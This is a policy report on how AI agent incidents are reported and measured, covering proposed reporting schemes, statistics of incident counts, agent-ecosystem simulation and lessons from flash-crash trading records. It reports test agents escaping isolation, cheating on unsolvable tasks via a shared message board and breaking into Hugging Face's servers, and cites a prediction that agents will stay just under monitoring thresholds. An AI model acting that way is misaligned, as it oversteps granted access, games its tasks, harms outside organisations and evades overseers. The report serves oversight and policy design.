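At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such events (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI has promised a more centralised process for handling incidents, and is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training or testing. These are internal procedures that OpenAI can change at will.

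The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a more uniform approach. On 4 August it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened it to public comment.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal under which members would report any incident in which an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses. Companies would have to report regardless of intent, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

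Members would have to keep prompts, tool calls, records of the agent's steps, and details of its identity, permissions and credentials. Reporting would then run as follows:

1. The member notifies any affected organisation as soon as possible.
2. Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential first report.
3. Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate.
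4. Within 90 days, it provides an update on what it has fixed.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend shared controls. Governments could only observe. The draft scheme is voluntary and gives those who report incidents no safe harbour, meaning no legal promise that their reports won't be used against them.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures would have met most of this timetable. If the deadlines had run from 20 July, the first report would have been due on 24 July and the public account on 19 August. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July and published its first account on 21 July, but did not publish the full technical report until 26 August.

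The near-miss rule could have made a bigger difference. If the discovery of 27 June had counted as a near miss, a first report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. An outside reader might have asked why agents that were supposed to work in isolation had a message board, and whether it was wise to continue.

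That assumes somebody would have filed the report. The staff on call had decided the test could go on, and people who don't think an event is serious enough to stop a test may not think it's worth reporting. A near-miss rule would therefore have to name specific events, such as any agent reaching the internet from a test that forbids it, and leave as little as possible to the judgement of the staff on duty.

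Incident reporting also needs a lower limit. If the start-up's monitor stops one wrong booking a day, it will generate 365 similar near misses a year. A regulator would learn nearly as much from a monthly count and one worked example, and would be less likely to overlook an important report.

SAFE covers security, so its list leaves out much of what can go wrong with agents. Ana's wrong date wouldn't be reportable, since her agent had permission to use the airline's website. A price spiral caused by thousands of permitted fare searches wouldn't be reportable either. The state and EU laws wouldn't cover these cases unless the damage became severe. None of these schemes clearly covers effects that build up across many agents.

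### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations for US states and the EU in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, draws on the Hugging Face case, and the facts of that case bear on each recommendation:

| Recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board by 27 June, two weeks before the breach |
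| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were taking an internal test, and most ran on an unreleased model |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR came by invitation and agreed its questions with OpenAI |
| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face went public without knowing whose agents they were |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | METR's transcripts had gaps and no times for individual actions |
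| Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports | OpenAI disclosed its role without one, and California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but METR's review did not cover it |

The recommendations on internal use and independent investigation would probably change the most. The one on internal use would remove much of the doubt about whether the EU rules apply to an unreleased model, and the one on independent investigation would let an investigator ask the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's review. Better attribution looks the hardest to achieve, at least for agents like these. A rule can require companies to label their agents' traffic, but an agent that has escaped its test environment may well reach the outside world by a route that adds no label.

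GovAI and the state laws both address developers of frontier models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that this is too narrow. The RAISE Act defines a frontier model by the money and computing power used to train it. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. By that standard, a small model that can move money from a bank account might deserve closer attention than a large one that only answers questions.

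Their other main concern is open models, which anyone can download and run. If Ana runs such a model on her own computer, its developer has nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Matias and Zhang therefore want companies across the supply chain to report incidents, from the developer to those that build and run agents. In Ana's case, the airline or the payment company could report a suspicious series of bookings, but might not know that an agent had made them. The memo also calls for cheaper ways to report, common standards for analysing incidents, and rules on investigators' conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are relevant to METR's review, which depended on OpenAI for access, data and free use of its models.

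A wider reporting duty is harder to administer. A rule for ten large developers would involve ten contacts and perhaps a few dozen reports a year, while a rule for every business that runs an agent could apply to hundreds of thousands of businesses. One compromise would be to give large developers a broad duty that includes near misses, and to have everyone else file a short form when an event harms somebody outside the company.

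### Why reports do not give a rate

Suppose the number of reported agent incidents triples in a year. Agents may have become more dangerous, but there are at least three other explanations. The number of reports is roughly

reports = *E* × *r* × *d* × *s*,

where *E* is the amount of activity, *r* is the share of it that goes wrong, *d* is the chance that somebody notices, and *s* is the chance that whoever notices files a report. Say that travel agents make a million bookings, one in 1,000 is wrong, people notice a fifth of the errors and report half of those. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 reports. The next year, the agents make three million bookings with half the error rate, and better monitoring catches two-fifths of the errors. There are now 3,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 300 reports, although each booking is half as likely to go wrong.

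Exposure data supplies *E*, and the Hugging Face case shows how much an estimated rate depends on it. About 700 agents joined the attack, out of what Wijk and colleagues describe as at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI withheld some of the exact quantities. The share that joined would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and less than 0.8% if it launched 90,000. This uncertainty alone could put a researcher's prediction of how often other agents would behave this way off by a factor of more than four.

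OpenAI did publish the total number of tasks in the test, and that one extra number makes a comparison possible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). This is much better evidence that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat than a collection of individual stories would be.

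Incident counts also depend on the unit used. The breach can be counted as one incident, 700 agents or 17,600 recorded actions. A database that counts it as one incident would give it the same weight as Ana's ticket.

These counts leave out events that nobody notices. OpenAI searched its records after the breach and, on 28 July, disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then reported unauthorised access by their own agents, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. A chart of known incidents would therefore show a sharp rise in the summer of 2026, but some of that rise came from companies looking harder, and at least one of the events had happened months earlier.

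Comparing two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose the start-up's monitor finds 60 wrong bookings in a month and customers complain about 40, with 12 bookings on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 that customers reported, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all errors, there were about 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The two lists contain only 88 different bookings, so about 112 went unnoticed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and checking how many turn up in a second catch.

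The estimate works only if the reports include something like a task identifier to show which bookings are on both lists. It also depends on the two sources detecting errors independently. If both mostly catch the obvious ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. And if an agent regularly pays €20 more than it needs to, but the monitor never has reason to flag it and the customer never has reason to complain, those bookings will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

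## What a simulation of many agents would need to observe

A regulator can use incident reports and exposure data to calculate an error rate for bookings that agents have already made, but not to predict what would happen if twice as many agents searched for the same fares, or if an airline halved its search limit on a busy morning. An ecosystem simulation might predict these effects if its builder had the right data.

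For a simulation of agents that book travel, the builder would need to find out:

- how many agents there are, and of which kinds
- which models and tools they share
- how they respond to situations such as a price rise or an error page
- which agents and services deal with which others, and how often
- how long each step takes, and what limits apply
- what goes wrong, and what happens as a result
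- how people and companies change their behaviour
- when companies update models or change rules

### The agents and what they have in common

People can copy or modify an agent at almost no cost, as Idowu and colleagues note, so the number of agents could double in minutes. A count of agents therefore needs a timestamp as well as a definition of what qualifies as one agent.

The mix of agents can matter as much as the number. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies populations of up to 500,000 software agents, each of which orders stock for a single product. When a shared charge for delivery capacity rises, some agents cut their orders sharply and others hardly react, so two populations with similar totals can respond differently. When the researchers changed the mix of high-demand and low-demand products, the error of a forecasting model that used only population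 totals rose from about 13% to more than 20%. The error of a model that also used a summary of the mix stayed at roughly 10% unless the change was extreme. These agents are much simpler than Ana's, but travel probably has a similar problem, because an agent booking a business trip may keep searching at any price while one booking a holiday gives up.

The builder also needs to know which agents share components. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes each market participant by five quantities: how far its agents can act without a person, how varied their models and data are, how similarly they react to the same signals, how much they depend on the same suppliers, and how well supervisors can reconstruct their decisions.

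Dependence on one supplier can raise the risk of many companies failing at once without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 500 travel companies has a 1% chance of a fault on any given day, so that an average of five have faults each day. If the faults are independent, the daily number is usually close to five and almost never exceeds 20. If all 500 companies use the same model and the fault lies in that model, they all fail together on about one day in 100 and have no faults on the other days.

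To model behaviour, the builder needs records of what agents saw as well as what they did. If Ana's agent gets an error page, it might try again, try another airline or give up. The records have to include searches that didn't end in a booking, because a builder who saw only completed bookings would conclude that agents always buy. Even a full year of logs may contain only two or three days on which an airline's website failed badly, and a regulator would most want to simulate those days.

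Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can put the same agent through a simulated outage a thousand times. To allow this, the start-up would have to share its scaffolding and instructions, and the AI company would have to keep the old model available. The results could still mislead if the simulated website differed from the real one in a way that affected the agent.

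### Timing, outcomes and change

How long agents wait before retrying determines whether anyone can step in. If 30% of searches on an airline's website fail and each failure triggers four more, every round of retries is 1.2 times as large as the last, and 1,000 searches grow to about 10,700 by the thirteenth round. This takes 26 seconds if agents retry after two seconds. If they wait ten minutes, it takes more than two hours, and the airline's staff have time to act. The surge would fade if the start-up allowed only three retries per failure. A count of users or bookings would not show the delay or the retry limit.

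Outcomes include prices paid, failed searches and tickets for the wrong month. The builder needs to set up the simulation with some of this data and test it with the rest, because a simulation tuned to match March's failures will match them even if its predictions for April are wrong.

People and companies also react to what happens. After a week of wrong tickets, some users would start checking dates themselves, the start-up might add a confirmation step, and the airline might block the start-up's agents. Others might change nothing. Chan and colleagues point out that users may find it hard to stop a malfunctioning agent if doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

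*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that advanced agents will learn to stay just below fixed monitoring limits, and recommends changing the criteria and keeping them hidden. For example, if a monitor flags any agent that makes ten searches a minute, many agents could soon be making nine. Someone building a simulation from measurements taken before the limit existed could then be badly wrong about how agents behave afterwards.

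One reason to record dates is to separate the possible causes of a change in agents' behavior. Suppose the average number of searches per booking falls from 12 to 8 in a week. A new model, a stricter limit at the airline or a fare sale could each explain the drop. If the builder knows that half the travel companies switched to the new model on Tuesday, they can compare those companies with the ones that didn't switch to see how much of the drop came from the model.

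### Records as a partial view

Even with all this data, the builder would be working from records of events that nobody saw in full. Statisticians often express this with an observation equation:

*y* = *H*(*x*) + *e*

Here *x* is the true state of the system at some moment, including every agent, search and price. *H* describes how that state is recorded, including what is left out or combined. *e* is error, and *y* is the data that reach the builder. The recorded data are a partial view of the true state, plus error.

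Suppose an airline receives 3,000 signed requests and 7,000 unsigned ones in an hour. *H* counts the signed requests but doesn't separate the unsigned ones sent by people from those sent by agents, so the record is the same whether agents sent none of the 7,000 or 5,000 of them. Another thousand hours of this data wouldn't show how many agents sent, but a different kind of record might, such as a count from the companies whose agents don't sign.

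Some errors are random and largely average out. Over 100 similar hours, the random error in the average falls to about a tenth of the error in one hour. But if the airline's software mistakes one agent in ten for a person, averaging doesn't remove that error. Records can also get worse when they matter most. An overloaded server may stop writing logs before it stops serving pages, so the busiest hour of the year could look quiet in the logs.

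The builder knows which simulated visitors are agents, but the real airline doesn't know which of its visitors are. To calibrate the simulation, the builder should therefore reduce the simulated traffic to the same two counts the airline has, signed and unsigned, before comparing it with the real data.

*AgentSchool* (2026), which describes a simulation of education, defines calibration as choosing the settings *θ* that minimise

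Σ *w* × *D*(simulated, real).

For each measured quantity, *D* is the distance between its simulated and real distributions, and *w* is the weight the builder gives that quantity. The weights should depend on the simulation's purpose. A simulation that reproduces daily bookings but not retries might be good enough to forecast sales but would be useless for predicting an outage.

### Two networks with the same totals

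The interaction network is especially easy to get wrong, because two very different networks can have the same totals. Suppose two networks each have 10,000 agents and an average of four links per agent, where a link means that two agents deal with each other. When an agent fails, for example by sending out bad data, the failure has a 0.2 chance of crossing each of its links.

In the even network, every agent has four links. In the uneven network, 10% of agents are hubs with 31 links each and the other 90% have one link each, so the average is still four (0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 1 = 4).

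In the even network, an agent that fails because of another agent received the failure through one of its four links. It can pass the failure on through the other three, so it causes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 further failures on average. The cascade therefore shrinks with every round and dies out. The first agent to fail can pass the failure along all four of its links, which gives an average of 0.8 failures in the next round. The average cascade therefore contains 1 + 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 3 agents.

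The calculation for the uneven network depends on which kind of agent is at the far end of a link:

1. The 1,000 hubs have 31,000 link ends between them, and the other 9,000 agents have 9,000.
2. If chance alone determines which ends connect, 31,000 ÷ 40,000 = 77.5% of links lead to a hub, which has 30 other links. The rest lead to an agent with no other link.
3. A newly failed agent therefore has 0.775 × 30 = 23.25 onward links on average.
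4. It causes 23.25 × 0.2 = 4.65 further failures, so the cascade can spread.

The general formula is *R* = *T* × (mean of *k*² − mean of *k*) ÷ mean of *k*, where *k* is an agent's number of links, *T* is the chance that a failure crosses a link and *R* is the number of further failures. The mean of *k*² is 16 in the even network and 97 in the uneven one. A regulator who knew only the numbers of agents and links could not tell the two networks apart.

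Past incidents might not reveal the difference either. Most first failures in the uneven network happen at agents with one link and spread no further. On the same assumptions, about 24% grow into a large cascade, which reaches nearly all the hubs and about 15% of the other agents, about 2,400 in total. After five separate first failures, there is about a one in four chance that no large cascade has happened.

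These figures assume a random network, in which each agent has a fixed number of links to randomly chosen agents. Real networks may be more tightly grouped. If the hubs formed closed groups of 32, with each hub linked only to the other 31 in its group, no failure could reach more than 32 agents. The even network is safe however its links are arranged, because an agent with three remaining links causes at most 0.6 further failures on average.

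Moltbook, a social platform whose members are AI agents, provides some evidence of what agent networks look like. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found an average of 19.03 links per agent but a median of five, and one agent had 16,879. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that the agents that start the most interactions are important to keeping the network connected.

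Moltbook is therefore closer to the uneven network, but it does not fit the assumption that links are random. Agents whose contacts also deal with each other are more common there than in nearly all the human networks used for comparison. This clustering can slow a cascade, so someone building a simulation would need to know more than how many links each agent has.

Moltbook is also a social network that researchers can study from the outside. Agents that buy flights may be linked in quite different ways, and nobody has a comparable map of them. *Internet 3.0* (2025) points out that when one agent calls another, the call is visible only to those two. The paper proposes that agents publish running totals of the quality, delay, cost and risk of their interactions, without prompts or user data. Researchers could map the network from these totals only if agents broke them down by counterparty.

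### What happened when bank supervisors guessed the links

Bank supervisors have had a similar problem for years. They often know each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not which banks were on the other side. To study how one bank's failure would affect the others, they have to estimate the individual loans. A standard method, maximum entropy, spreads every bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow.

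*Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) tests this method against the actual loans between all Italian banks. Spreading the loans evenly usually made failures look less contagious than they were, but under some conditions, which depended partly on how much capital the banks held, it made them look more contagious. Because the error can go in either direction, a supervisor can't correct for it by simply adding a safety margin.

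Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, ran a much wider test, using 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions for which the true links were known. They used seven methods to rebuild each network from the institutions' totals alone. No method was best on every measure. Those that used as few links as possible best reproduced who dealt with whom, while those that spread the money evenly best reproduced the size of the exposures.

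Their data also include two real markets that somewhat resemble the two invented networks. Denmark's overnight lending market and the UK market for credit default swaps (a form of insurance against default) both averaged 5.5 links per institution, but the median was five in Denmark and only one in the UK. The UK market was also far larger, with about 336 institutions compared with Denmark's 14.

The pattern of links matters less for some questions. Anand and colleagues also ranked institutions by how much of the others' lending would be at risk if each one failed. The methods that spread loans evenly reproduced this ranking best, which suggests that the ranking depended more on the size of the exposures than on the pattern of links. But this only compares the methods with each other, so even the best ones may have ranked many institutions wrongly.

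*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) makes the best case for totals. It found that a suitable model based on balance sheets usually estimated risk well for the banking system as a whole. The estimates diverged significantly in turbulent periods, including after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and were typically too high or too low for individual banks, whose risk depended on their place in the network. A regulator could perhaps use totals to follow the general level of risk from agents, but totals would be a poor basis for deciding which company to warn during an outage.

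Bank supervisors also start with better totals because banks report their balance sheets under common accounting rules, whereas each AI company chooses its own units for measuring agent use.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

A travel simulation needs travellers as well as agents, and builders increasingly use language models to play the travellers. Several 2026 studies compared these kinds of simulated people with real ones. Two used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer.

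*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer across 165 tasks. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

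A model can be unlike people in one way and close to them in another. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for its style of communication. Yet when it played the customer, agents' success rates differed from their rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across tasks grouped by difficulty, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A builder who cares only about how many bookings succeed might accept GPT-4o as a simulated customer, but one who wants to know how angry customers react to an outage shouldn't.

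Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Simulation* how an average can hide large errors. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. The average of 50% was close to the agent's 45.2% success rate with real customers in the United States. But the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points, and the errors mostly cancelled out because they went in opposite directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with real ones 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the real rate was 39.0%.

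The gap was also wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors at different stages of an evaluation multiply. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of the valid information, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban offers this as a rough bound, not a theorem. Caban also warns that agreement between judges proves little if they are all judging the same distorted simulation. For the same reason, a regulator should give little weight to agreement among three travel simulations if the same model plays the travellers in all of them.

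### Correcting a simulation with field data

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested simulated shoppers against 67 past marketing experiments. In each experiment, a large online shop had shown customers two versions of its marketing material and counted the clicks. Hut and Masoero gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 of the real customers and asked it how each would respond to both versions.

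The simulated shoppers reacted too strongly, so the predicted effects were much larger than the real ones. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in about 70% of cases. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and even a repeat of the real experiment would have agreed with the original only 69% of the time.

Hut and Masoero corrected the size of the simulated effects by running the simulation on a period before each experiment and comparing the results with what the same customers had done. They then applied the resulting correction to the experiment. In the 16 experiments where they tried this, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about nine. But most of the real effects were small, so any correction that pulled the predictions towards zero would have helped. The result is good evidence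 that field data can correct exaggerated reactions, but weak evidence that the simulation can tell good marketing from bad.

They also warn that one model playing every shopper may give responses that are too alike. This is a flaw when simulating people, but real agents that run on the same model may well be alike in the same way.

Wang and colleagues made a similar correction to their forecasts of stock deliveries. They trained a forecasting model entirely in simulation, then adjusted it with a linear formula based on early real data. Its average error fell from 15.2% to 9.8% in normal operation, and from 11.1% to 6.9% when the delivery target was 20% lower. The same adjustment worsened a model that forecast each product separately and added up the results, raising its error from 16.4% to 20.1% in normal operation. Wang and colleagues think a linear correction couldn't fix the mismatch between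 that model's structure and reality. A travel simulation that left out retries would probably have the same problem, however much booking data its builder collected.

A stricter check is to change something in the real world and see whether the simulation predicted the result. *MAS4BE* (2026) describes a simulation of merchants and sales agents that runs daily to help plan a company's sales work. Its developers checked it by replaying past data and running a randomised online experiment. An airline could test a travel simulation by applying a stricter search limit to a random half of the start-ups and comparing the result with the forecast, though a regulator couldn't cause an outage for the same purpose.

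Each of these three studies covers a single business, but a simulation of agents from hundreds of companies would need field data from many of those companies.

 

### Raw records, samples and summaries

A well-chosen summary can replace a lot of raw data. A regulator needs only two sums to tell the two invented networks apart: the sum of all the agents' link counts and the sum of the squares of those counts. The first is 40,000 in both networks, which is twice the number of links because each link joins two agents. The second is 160,000 in the even network and 970,000 in the uneven one. Companies could calculate their share of both sums without naming any counterparty, but the sums wouldn't show whether the hubs form closed groups.

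A small sample would work too, as long as each sampled agent's record gives its full number of links. If 10% of agents are hubs, the chance that 50 randomly chosen agents include no hub is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sampling links instead of agents would be misleading, because if the regulator kept a random 10% of links, a hub with 31 links would appear to have about three.

Samples can also represent very large populations. Wang and colleagues found that about 20,000 agents were enough to predict the response of 500,000, though they tested this only on stock orders. But a random sample would probably miss a single giant hub like the one on Moltbook. The safest design therefore collects complete data from the largest services and a sample from the rest.

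Raw records are hardest to replace when the order of events matters. To trace how a failure spread from one agent to the next, an investigator needs times and identifiers from every company involved. If each company sampled its records independently, few of these sequences would be complete. Records of how agents respond to unusual situations also need full detail, but a sample of whole tasks is enough for common situations.

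Raw data don't always have to leave the company that holds them. The central banks in Anand and colleagues' study couldn't share their confidential data across borders, so researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code locally and shared only summary results. Companies could calibrate parts of a simulation in the same way, as long as they recorded their data in compatible formats.

Activity logs would supply more of the needed data than any other proposal, but mostly one company at a time. Stein suggests extending monitoring from agents' tools to whole agent systems and to their actual actions on markets and payment networks, which would fill some of the gaps in this table:

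| Observation | Proposals that would supply it | Detail and speed | Form needed | What none would supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and kinds of agents | Agent identifiers; usage disclosure | Signed requests by company, within seconds; published totals, weeks or months later | Summary by kind and hour | Agents that don't sign and that no company counts |
| Shared models and tools | Identifiers that include the system version; activity logs | Exact version for each action, where recorded | Summary by company | Hidden suppliers; weaknesses that different models share |
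| Responses to situations | Activity logs | Every step, after the event | Raw records for a sample of whole tasks | Behaviour in situations that haven't happened yet |
| Who deals with whom, and how often | Activity logs joined by a shared task identifier; agent identifiers in part | Each interaction, but only where every company passes the identifier on | Complete data for the largest hubs and a sample of the rest | A map across all companies |
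| Delays and limits | Activity logs; real-time monitoring | Fractions of a second in logs; running totals within seconds | Summary for normal days; raw times for outages | Limits that no agent has reached yet |
| Outcomes and failures | Incident reports; real-time monitoring; activity logs | Serious events within days or weeks; blocked actions at once | Raw records for rare failures; counts for common ones | Harm that nobody notices, or that builds up from harmless actions |
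| How people and companies adapt | Activity logs of approvals and interruptions; usage disclosure | Partial, over months | Repeated samples of the same users and companies | Their reasons, and what people do after they stop using agents |
| Dates of model updates and rule changes | Identifiers that include the system version; activity logs | To the minute for models, where recorded | A shared list of dates | Changes to airlines' pricing rules and to hidden monitoring limits |

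## What records of automated trading and driving have shown

Financial trading companies and companies that make or run self-driving cars already have to give regulators records of what their automated systems do. These records have let researchers explain one market crash in detail and have helped start many investigations into cars. But the reporting has been slow to set up and expensive, and the records have been easy to misread.

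### The flash crash, account by account

The flash crash of 2010 began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

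At the average volume of the previous three days, 9% would have been about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken more than two hours. Instead, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised and began to recover. But the fall had spread to the stock market, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

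*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used the records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The exchange had given these records to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, where all four researchers had worked. Each record gives the buyer's and seller's account numbers, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, the trade's order within that second, and which side accepted an offer already waiting.

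The records don't say what kind of trader owns an account, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour:

1. They looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account qualified if its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume, and if it typically strayed from that position by no more than 0.5% of volume during the day.
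2. They called the 16 intermediaries with the most trades High Frequency Traders, and the rest Market Makers.
3. Among the other accounts, those that traded fewer than ten contracts in a day became Small Traders.
4. Those that ended the day with a position of at least 15% of their volume became Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers.
5. The remainder became Opportunistic Traders.

The researchers classified accounts as intermediaries using only data from the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its classification.

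The 16 High Frequency Traders were about 0.1% of the accounts active on 6 May but accounted for 28.6% of trading volume. Yet they never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, far more than these two groups were willing to hold. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess, many of them probably because they could sell shares at the same time.

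The researchers also tested whether the intermediaries behaved differently in the crash by comparing each group's purchases in every second with the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20. Normally, when the price fell by one tick (the smallest possible change, worth $12.50 a contract), Market Makers bought about 15 contracts in the same second. During the crash they bought only about one, and made up the difference later. High Frequency Traders normally sold about 31 contracts when the price fell by a tick, and the researchers found little sign that this changed in the crash.

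That second result is weaker than the first. The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, and the statistical model explains only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in High Frequency Traders' holdings, so a moderate change in their strategy could have gone undetected.

Still, nobody could have done this analysis with the market's totals alone, which show that the price fell and volume doubled but not who stopped buying. The account numbers on both sides of each trade also provide a complete map of who dealt with whom, which anyone building an agent simulation would badly want.

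The records leave out orders that never led to a trade, so Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fastest traders were reacting to private information or to other traders changing their offers. Access to the records was also restricted. The researchers published results only for groups of accounts, and the CFTC reviewed the paper before its release. Regulators used a preliminary version in their 2010 report, but the *Journal of Finance* didn't accept the paper until June 2016.

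### A simulation of the same market

*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation with similar types of trader. Its agents are "zero-intelligence", meaning they have no goals and place orders at random. Each type places orders at its own typical speed and distance from the current price, and the types trade in roughly the same proportions as in the real market.

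The simulated market resembled the real one in its price changes and volatility. According to *Post Flash Crash Recovery*, by Veryzhenko and Oriol, Paddrik and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had produced a "hot potato" effect, passing contracts quickly among themselves. This would have mattered because the selling program sold more as trading volume rose. If fast traders pass 1,000 contracts around ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the program sells 900 more contracts although no new buyer has arrived.

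The hot-potato explanation is compatible with the finding that fast traders didn't change their behaviour, because the same habits can be harmless on a quiet day and damaging when a large seller trades faster as market volume rises. A simulation can reveal this kind of interaction, which wouldn't be visible in one trader's records.

I would not call the model a successful prediction, though.

The simulation's builders knew about the crash before they started, and they had only one such crash to match. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the simulation as confirming their categories of trader, but it was set up with trading rates from the same market, so some of the agreement came from the setup. Models of this kind are better at showing how a rule change would affect different traders than at predicting how volatile a market will be.

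Later models are more detailed. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) simulates E-mini prices by the millisecond. Trade records that give times only to the nearest second can't show whether a model is accurate at that scale.

### One audit trail for the whole stock market

E-minis trade on a single exchange, so one company's records covered the whole market. But US shares trade in many places, and in 2010 Nasdaq's exchanges handled only about a third of the trading in stocks listed on Nasdaq.

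Anyone who sees only part of a trader's activity can misclassify the trader. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares on one exchange and sells 1,000 on another. By the rules above, the first exchange would classify the firm as a Fundamental Buyer and the second would classify it as a Fundamental Seller, while the combined records would show that it ended the day with no net position. Similarly, an AI agent that searches five airlines and buys from one looks to the other four like a visitor who never buys.

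The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail in 2010 and adopted the rule for it in 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. This central database covers every quote, order, route and trade in US stocks and options. Exchanges and brokers each report their own part, so that a regulator can follow one order from the broker through every exchange that handled it.

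The exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory bodies run the database jointly, and each has a vote on its operating committee. Critics say this gives too much influence to groups that own several exchanges, according to the law firm Katten. Katten also reports that the yearly cost has grown from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million.

Much of the legal fight has been about who pays for the database. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan but left the database intact. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* explains that the court objected both to letting the exchanges pass on all their costs and to the SEC's outdated economic analysis.

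In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Citadel Securities and the association also challenged that plan in court.

Other opponents object to the database itself. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that Congress never authorised it and that the costs passed on to investors are a tax no legislature approved (statement in National Law Review, *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order*, 2025). In February 2025 the SEC gave some ground on privacy when it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

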